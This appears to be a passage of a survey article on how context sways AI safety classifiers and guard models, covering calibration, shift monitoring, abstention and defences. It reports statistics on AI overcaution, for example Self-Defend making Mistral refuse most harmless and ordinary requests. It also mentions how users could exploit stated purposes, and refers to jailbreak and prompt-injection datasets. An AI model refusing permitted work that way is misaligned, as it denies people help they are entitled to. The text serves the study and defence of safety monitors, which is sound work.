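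Zheng and colleagues took the harmless purposes from annotations that people had checked, so every user in the benchmark is honest. A real system can't check whether someone is taking a marketing course. Suppose the probability of bad intent is 50%, and 60% of harmless users state a particular purpose but only 20% of users with bad intent do. Stating it then lowers the probability to 25%. If people with bad intent learn that this works and 60% of them state the purpose too, the probability stays at 50%. A stated purpose is therefore good evidence only as long as few people exploit it. Under the first view, a model avoids this problem by ignoring such statements, but it then refuses honest users who have explained themselves.

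A model can avoid part of this dilemma by giving information that serves the stated purpose and would be safe even if the user were lying. The researchers' lists contain only such information. For the drain-cleaner question, a model can tell the parent to call poison control and not to make the child vomit, and can list the symptoms that need an ambulance, without saying how much would be dangerous. Models gave only some of this information even when the purpose was clear from the start, so some of them could have been more helpful without trusting the user more.

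### Harm that the model has to infer

Relevant context can also make a request more harmful. For example, a neutral question about a long document can amount to a request for dangerous help once the reader connects several passages. Even on the first view, such context should change the verdict.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* compared 15 models on harmful aims that were either stated or had to be inferred. When the text stated the aim, an average of 95% to 100% of responses were safe, depending on context length. When models had to infer it, 52% to 60% were safe without padding and 40% to 45% were safe in contexts of 64,000 tokens. The study classed a response as unsafe only if it received the highest harm score, so partly harmful responses counted as safe.

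The models' reading ability doesn't seem to explain the difference, since GPT-OSS-20B correctly inferred 95% to 100% of comparable harmless aims, even in the longest contexts. More reasoning before the answer helped. GPT-OSS-120B's share of safe responses in the longest contexts rose from 12% at low effort to 63% at high effort. At low effort, GPT-OSS-20B most often failed by putting the information together in its written reasoning without recognising the result as harmful.

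A system prompt asking models to consider the harm of the combined information worked better, but it made two of the three tested models refuse more harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

| Model | Safe responses to inferred harm | Harmless sensitive requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% → 99% | 2.3% → 13.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68% → 97% | 4.7% → 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% → 76% | 3.3% → 1.7% |

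Whether the prompt is worth using depends on how common harmful requests are relative to harmless ones. If GPT-5.2 receives one request of this harmful kind for every 100 harmless sensitive ones, the prompt causes about 50 needless refusals for each harmful response it prevents. If the two kinds are equally common, it prevents about two harmful responses for each needless refusal. With the prompt, GPT-4.1 made fewer errors of both kinds, so its original errors can't all have come from a badly placed threshold.

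### Why one robustness score hides the problem

The same model can keep its verdict when the policy changes, yet change it after reading an irrelevant passage about household chemicals. A verdict changes only when the evidence moves the model's confidence past a threshold. Suppose a model is 99% sure that a text is unsafe and would call it safe only if that confidence fell below 50%. Evidence that divides the odds by four leaves it 96% sure, so the verdict stays the same. If the model is only 55% sure, an irrelevant passage that lowers the odds by a fifth is enough to change the verdict. A new policy often requires a model to reverse verdicts it is sure of, whereas irrelevant text only has to affect borderline ones. The low correction rate for confident errors in Casanova and colleagues' study fits this explanation.

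Borderline cases don't explain all the changed verdicts, however. In Weng and colleagues' main tests, rewording a policy without changing its meaning flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the disagreement between plain reruns. Between 18% and 43% of all observed flips were on clear cases after such rewording. Moving an exception to a different place in the policy was the most disruptive change for three of the four main judges. Weng and colleagues conclude that meaningless rewording affects judges about as much as real policy changes do, but in their own figures, changing the policy from strict to lenient had at least three times the effect of rewording.

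Robustness scores often count any change in the verdict as a fault, even when the context should change it. In a made-up example, three classifiers judge 200 requests with and without context, and the context should reverse the verdict on 20 of them. All the verdicts without context are correct for the request alone.

| Classifier | Needed changes made (of 20) | Unneeded changes made (of 180) | Flip rate | Errors with context |
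|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 2 | 10% | 4 |
| B | 4 | 16 | 10% | 32 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0% | 20 |

A and B have the same flip rate, but B makes eight times as many errors. C looks perfectly robust but makes five times as many errors as A.

The two kinds of change need separate measurements, as tests of real judges show. Alloula and colleagues gave judges 194 English requests containing new slang, each with a short explanation. A correct explanation of the slang raised average F1 by 0.06, while one taken from another request hardly affected it. But the judges that changed the most verdicts after relevant explanations also tended to change the most after irrelevant ones. F1 can therefore stay stable while verdicts change, because the changes cancel out. Responsiveness to explanations wasn't significantly correlated with responsiveness to a new policy, and neither was significantly correlated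 with accuracy. But with only 13 judges, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.55 to be significant, so the test could have missed a moderate one.

Weng and colleagues do test both kinds of change, but they also combine the results into one Policy Invariance Score:

score = max(0, 1 − S × [0.4E + 0.3(1 − R) + 0.3U])

E is the excess flip rate after equivalent rewording, set to zero if negative. R is the share of strict-to-lenient flips that go in the expected direction. U is the share of all flips after equivalent rewording that occur on clear cases, and S is a scaling constant. The judges' scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.70. R measures only direction, so a judge that changes two verdicts out of 200, both correctly, gets the same R as one that correctly changes 100. The score therefore can't identify a judge that changes too few verdicts. Weng and colleagues recommend publishing the separate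 results alongside the score, and the number of verdicts that changed under the lenient policy would identify such a judge.

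## What makes the decision steadier, and at what cost?

The simplest way to stop surrounding examples from influencing a judgement is to remove them. More complex methods keep the examples and correct the score, monitor incoming requests for changes, or leave doubtful cases undecided. Each method corrects some kinds of shift but not others.

### A fresh context for each item

An operator can give a classifier each item in a new prompt, with only the policy. Neighbouring items then can't cause assimilation or contrast, but the classifier's own bias remains. For example, Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that Llama 3 8B over-flagged single sentences.

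The classifier also has to process the policy again for each item. With a policy of 1,000 tokens and 100 comments of 30 tokens each, one shared prompt contains 4,000 tokens, while separate prompts contain 103,000 in total. Reusing the computation for the policy can reduce the extra processing.

Judging each message alone has a more serious drawback, which is that the system loses relevant history. It can't connect the drain-cleaner question with an earlier one about hiding a bitter taste in juice, and it also ignores the parent's explanation. An operator can limit this loss by keeping the user's own messages and removing other users' items and retrieved documents. Telling a guard to ignore retrieved passages, or raising its reasoning effort, had only small effects in She and colleagues' tests.

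Repeating a judgement and taking the majority verdict reduces random variation, but it doesn't remove the influence of context and can make it larger. If context raises the probability of a flag from 40% to 60%, the majority of 11 runs flags the item 25% of the time without the context and 75% with it.

### Subtracting the bias of the prompt

Some classifiers need surrounding examples because they learn the task from them. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) studied such classifiers using GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models. In one test, GPT-3 labelled film reviews as positive or negative after being shown four labelled examples. Changing only the order of those examples could move its accuracy from 54% to 93%.

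GPT-3 favoured labels that were common in the prompt (assimilation) and labels that appeared near its end. After three positive demonstrations followed by one negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of the reviews negative. It favoured the label of the last two demonstrations even when both labels were equally common, so balancing the labels isn't enough to remove the bias.

Their remedy, contextual calibration, measures the bias with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". After one pair of demonstrations, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, although nothing in it favours either label. The correction divides each label's probability by the probability that the same label receives for the empty input. With two labels, this amounts to subtracting the bias on the log odds scale:

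corrected log odds = ln[p/(1 − p)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)]

For a harmfulness classifier, p is the probability of "harmful" for the item and p₀ is the probability of "harmful" for "N/A". Suppose p₀ is 61.8% and the drain-cleaner question scores 60%. The corrected log odds are 0.405 − 0.481 = −0.076, or a probability of 48%, so the classifier judges the question harmless. The correction raises the threshold for the original score from 50% to 61.8%. It doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can correct a shifted threshold but can't restore a lost ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

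Zhao and colleagues corrected a model's predictions using its average results for three empty inputs, such as "N/A". This improved accuracy by up to 30 percentage points without more labelled examples. But the method assumes that an empty input should be equally likely to receive either label. That makes sense for film reviews but not for harm, because "N/A" is harmless. If a good classifier gives "N/A" a 2% probability of harm, the correction lowers the threshold to 2% and the classifier flags many harmless requests.

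*Batch Calibration* (2023) found a related problem in tasks that compare two texts. If both are "N/A", the model may judge that one follows from the other because they match. The paper instead estimates the bias from the average score over real inputs. When the task is judging harm, however, that average also depends on how many of the inputs are harmful. If most are harmless and the average score is 5%, the threshold would fall to 5%. An operator would need to calibrate towards the expected share of harmful items instead of an even split.

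Calculating the average separately for each batch would also introduce a contrast effect. An item with a score of 40% would be above the threshold in a batch that averages 30% and below it in one that averages 60%. Calculating the average from one fixed sample avoids this.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested calibration methods on harm labels, using nine guard models and 12 benchmarks. They measured expected calibration error by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. If a guard is 95% confident in a group of predictions but only 80% are correct, that group's gap is 15 points. Even the best guards had average errors of 14.4 points on requests and 11.4 on responses, and most guards tended to be overconfident.

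Contextual calibration worked well for requests, while temperature scaling was better for responses. Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a constant fitted to labelled examples. With a constant of 2, a confidence of 90% becomes 75%. The scaling makes the confidence more realistic but never changes which label is more likely, so it changes no verdicts at a threshold of 50%. Liu and colleagues' results show that calibration can make a guard's confidence more trustworthy, but not that it makes the guard's verdicts less dependent on context.

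### Detecting a change in the traffic

A correction made at launch can become outdated when the requests change. Operators rarely get correct labels in real time, so a monitor has to work from the classifier's scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested one that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

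D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

F(x) is the share of scores at or below x, so D is the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a limit set using streams without a shift. In the earlier example where every score rose by 1.3, D for harmless requests would be about 0.48. The limit in one of Leong's tests was 0.29, so the monitor would probably have detected the shift, even though the AUC stayed the same.

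The main experiment used four safety classifiers: Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma, and two small ones that Leong had fine-tuned. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful prompts. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the monitor raised an alarm only after the change and raised none on a matching stream with no change. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every run, so every failure was a false alarm.

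The delay depended on both the classifier and the kind of change. When the prompts were paraphrased, it averaged 28 prompts with one of the small classifiers and 86 with ShieldGemma. Results for one classifier are therefore little help in predicting how quickly the monitor would work with another.

Detection was also easier in these streams than it would usually be, because they switched completely from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. The experiment therefore shows that the monitor can detect a changed mix of prompts, but not that it can detect a fall in accuracy. In a simulation where only part of the traffic changed, the monitor detected the change 80% of the time only when at least 20% of the traffic had changed. Even then, detection took about 365 prompts.

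Ordinary variety in the traffic can also trigger false alarms. When Leong mixed conversations, code and creative writing that one of the small classifiers had scored as safe, the share of streams with false alarms rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the limit on similarly mixed traffic reduced it to 2.6%. An operator therefore needs a representative sample of normal use to set the limit, and a new sample whenever normal use changes.

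### Leaving unclear cases undecided

After an alarm, the system still has to decide what to do with new requests. Conformal prediction lets it abstain when more than one label is plausible. It starts with labelled examples and calculates a number for each one:

a = 1 − the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label

To aim for 90% coverage, it chooses a cutoff q so that about 90% of these numbers are no larger than q. For a new request, it keeps every label with a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one label remains, the system uses it. If both or neither remain, it abstains and can pass the request to a person or a stronger model.

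Suppose q is 0.7, so the system keeps any label with a probability of at least 30%. If the drain-cleaner question has a 40% probability of being harmful, both labels remain and the system abstains. For a request with a 10% probability of being harmful, the system keeps only the label "harmless".

With a small adjustment to q for the sample size, the remaining labels include the correct one at least 90% of the time, provided the new requests come from the same distribution as the labelled examples. But this guarantee is an average over all requests. If only 1% are harmful, it could hold even if the system ruled out the correct label for every one of them.

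A distribution shift breaks the guarantee. Leong tried to restore it by giving more weight to labelled examples that resembled the new traffic. A second model estimated these weights by learning to distinguish old requests from new ones, using the safety classifier's internal representation of each text. For three of the four classifiers, this model separated the two so well that every old example received the minimum weight. With all the weights equal, the adaptation had almost no effect, and the system gave no warning of the failure.

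The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², a common check meant to show how many examples still contribute after weighting, would also have missed the failure. It is highest when all the weights are equal, even if they are equal because the method has failed.

Llama Guard 3's coverage fell from 89% to about 18% on paraphrased prompts, and adaptation raised it only to about 19%. Compressing the internal representation to 32 numbers per text worked much better on another set of prompts, raising coverage from 56% to 89% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69% to 90% for ShieldGemma.

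However, Leong did not measure how often the system abstained. Keeping both labels always counts as covering the correct one, so the gain may have come from leaving more requests undecided. The calibration examples were also all harmless, while those after the shift were all labelled harmful, so the coverage figures reflect both a change in wording and a complete change in the base rate.

### What reweighting can repair

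In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both the benefit of such repairs and the share of cases left undecided. Their system acts only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. It chooses this threshold so that a statistical test can certify at least 90% precision (the share of its decisions that are correct).

Certifying that at most 10% of accepted examples are wrong requires labelled data. If none of the accepted examples is wrong, 29 are enough to pass the test at the 5% level, because 0.9²⁹ is below 0.05. With a true error rate of 5%, an 80% chance of passing requires 179 accepted examples. If the operator wants a separate guarantee for each of 50 groups, each group needs 450. If the true error rate is 9%, close to the limit, each group needs 13,407.

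The experiments on distribution shift used the CLINC dataset, which covers user intents rather than harm. The system had to identify what a user wanted from a virtual assistant, and some requests were out of scope because they matched none of the known intents. When the share of out-of-scope requests rose to 30%, the old threshold's precision fell to 75.3%.

To repair this, Priye and colleagues resampled the labelled data to match the new mix and then reset the threshold. The resampling requires knowing the new share of out-of-scope requests, so they also tried estimating the weights from the new requests.

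| Repair after the base rate changed | Precision | Cases decided | Errors per 1,000 requests | Undecided per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known new base rate | 93.5% | 45.5% | 30 | 545 |
| Estimated weights | 86.7% | 68.7% | 91 | 313 |

Only the first repair reached the 90% target, and it left more than half the requests undecided. Reweighting works here because each kind of request still looks the same and only the proportions have changed.

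A change in what the labels mean was much harder to correct for. Priye and colleagues simulated it by turning some of the system's confident correct answers into errors while leaving the requests unchanged. A similar change would occur if a platform started to allow profanity without updating its classifier. The posts and their scores would stay the same, so neither reweighting nor Leong's monitor would respond to the change.

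New labels can reveal such a change, but slowly. At a severity of 2.5%, a monitor that labelled a small sample of the traffic detected the change in only 11.3% of trials within 2,000 checks. At 5%, recalibrating on new labels restored precision to 91.3%, but the system decided only 51.7% of cases. At 10%, no threshold passed the test and the system abstained on every case.

A good classifier can abstain on far fewer cases when nothing has shifted. In a separate test on online comments, a simple moderation model could decide 97% of cases with a certified precision of 90%. Requiring a separate guarantee for each of five groups reduced the share of cases decided to 85%. These figures don't show how well the repairs would work for harm labels after a shift.

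### Predicting when a guard is wrong

Another approach uses a second model to decide which of a guard's verdicts to trust. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (*CorrectGuard*, 2026) designed it for companies that can't let staff read users' requests. The second model takes a request and the guard's verdict and predicts whether the verdict is correct. It learns from labelled public data and needs no access to the guard's internal workings.

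The three Microsoft researchers used 13 datasets and tested each prediction method on a dataset left out of its training. The datasets covered harmful requests, attempts to evade a model's refusals, and prompt injection, in which text from an outside source contains instructions meant to take control of the model. The best results came from GPT-5.4 with ten labelled demonstrations in its prompt.

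| Guard model | Guard's verdicts correct | Correct predictions by the best GPT-5.4 version |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% |

With only two labels, predicting that a guard is wrong is the same as giving the opposite verdict, so part of the improvement may come from GPT-5.4 judging these requests better than the guards do. Some of the guards' errors may also reflect different policies, because a model built to detect harmful content may not be meant to detect every kind of prompt injection. The gains were uneven. For Qwen3Guard, two of the three GPT-5.4 versions improved accuracy on only six of the 13 datasets.

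Smaller models fine-tuned for the task were less accurate but provided a confidence score, which an operator can use to rank the guard's verdicts. Accepting all the verdicts would mean an error rate of 33% to 44%, depending on the guard. To keep errors among accepted verdicts to 10%, an operator using the best rankings could accept only 24% to 36% of the verdicts. Allowing 15% errors would raise that share to 38% to 52%. The rest would need a stronger model or human review, but a company that can't let people read the requests couldn't use human review.

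Choosing the cutoff is also difficult. Faulkner and colleagues found these figures using the correct labels for the test data, which a company wouldn't have for its own traffic. It couldn't rely on the confidence scores either, because even the best model's average calibration error on new datasets was about 21 points. The method works better for finding verdicts to review than for estimating how often a guard is wrong.

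### Extra safety checks and harmless requests

Many defences add safety instructions or checks around a chat model. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* tested 11 of them on six older open models. Self-Defend, in which the model examines a request before answering it, was the strongest at blocking unsafe requests.

The table shows how Self-Defend changed each model's behaviour. The last column is a rough estimate of d′ from the published rates. It counts an unsafe request as refused if the model didn't accept it.

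| Model | Unsafe XSTest requests accepted | Safe XSTest requests fully refused | Ordinary requests fully refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5% → 1.5% | 4.8% → 17.2% | 1.6% → 4.4% | 3.1 → 3.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 15.0% → 0.5% | 8.0% → 52.4% | 1.6% → 36.6% | 2.4 → 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1% → 8.5% | 6.8% → 21.6% | 1.6% → 29.9% | 2.4 → 2.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 31.5% → 2.0% | 0.8% → 34.4% | 2.8% → 6.7% | 2.9 → 2.5 |
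| Mistral 7B | 28.0% → 1.0% | 0.4% → 80.8% | 2.0% → 67.7% | 3.2 → 1.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.1% → 0% | 6.4% → 53.2% | 2.8% → 14.6% | Can't calculate |

Self-Defend mainly lowered the threshold for refusal in Llama and Qwen. In Mistral, it also sharply reduced the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and the model refused most of the harmless ones. By contrast, including boundary pairs in training improved this ability in López-Ávila and colleagues' experiment.

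Another defence rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability. It fully refused 43% to 45% of ordinary requests but only 12% to 20% of the safe XSTest prompts, so it was probably reacting to unusual text rather than signs of harm. It reduced acceptance of unsafe requests by at most 3.5 percentage points. The paper still recommends such filters as a default for general assistants because they hardly affected scores on mathematics and knowledge tests, but those tests don't show how often the filters refuse ordinary requests.

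Adding demonstrations of refusal, the method Wei and colleagues proposed, made three models accept fewer unsafe requests and the other three accept more. Mistral's acceptance rate for unsafe requests rose from 28% to 35%.

Some defences also make models less accurate or slower. With Self-Defend, Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 55% to about 1%, and Qwen2's fell from 80% to 50%, while Llama's didn't change. SmoothLLM, which runs several altered copies of each request, increased Llama's response time and energy use by more than 400%.
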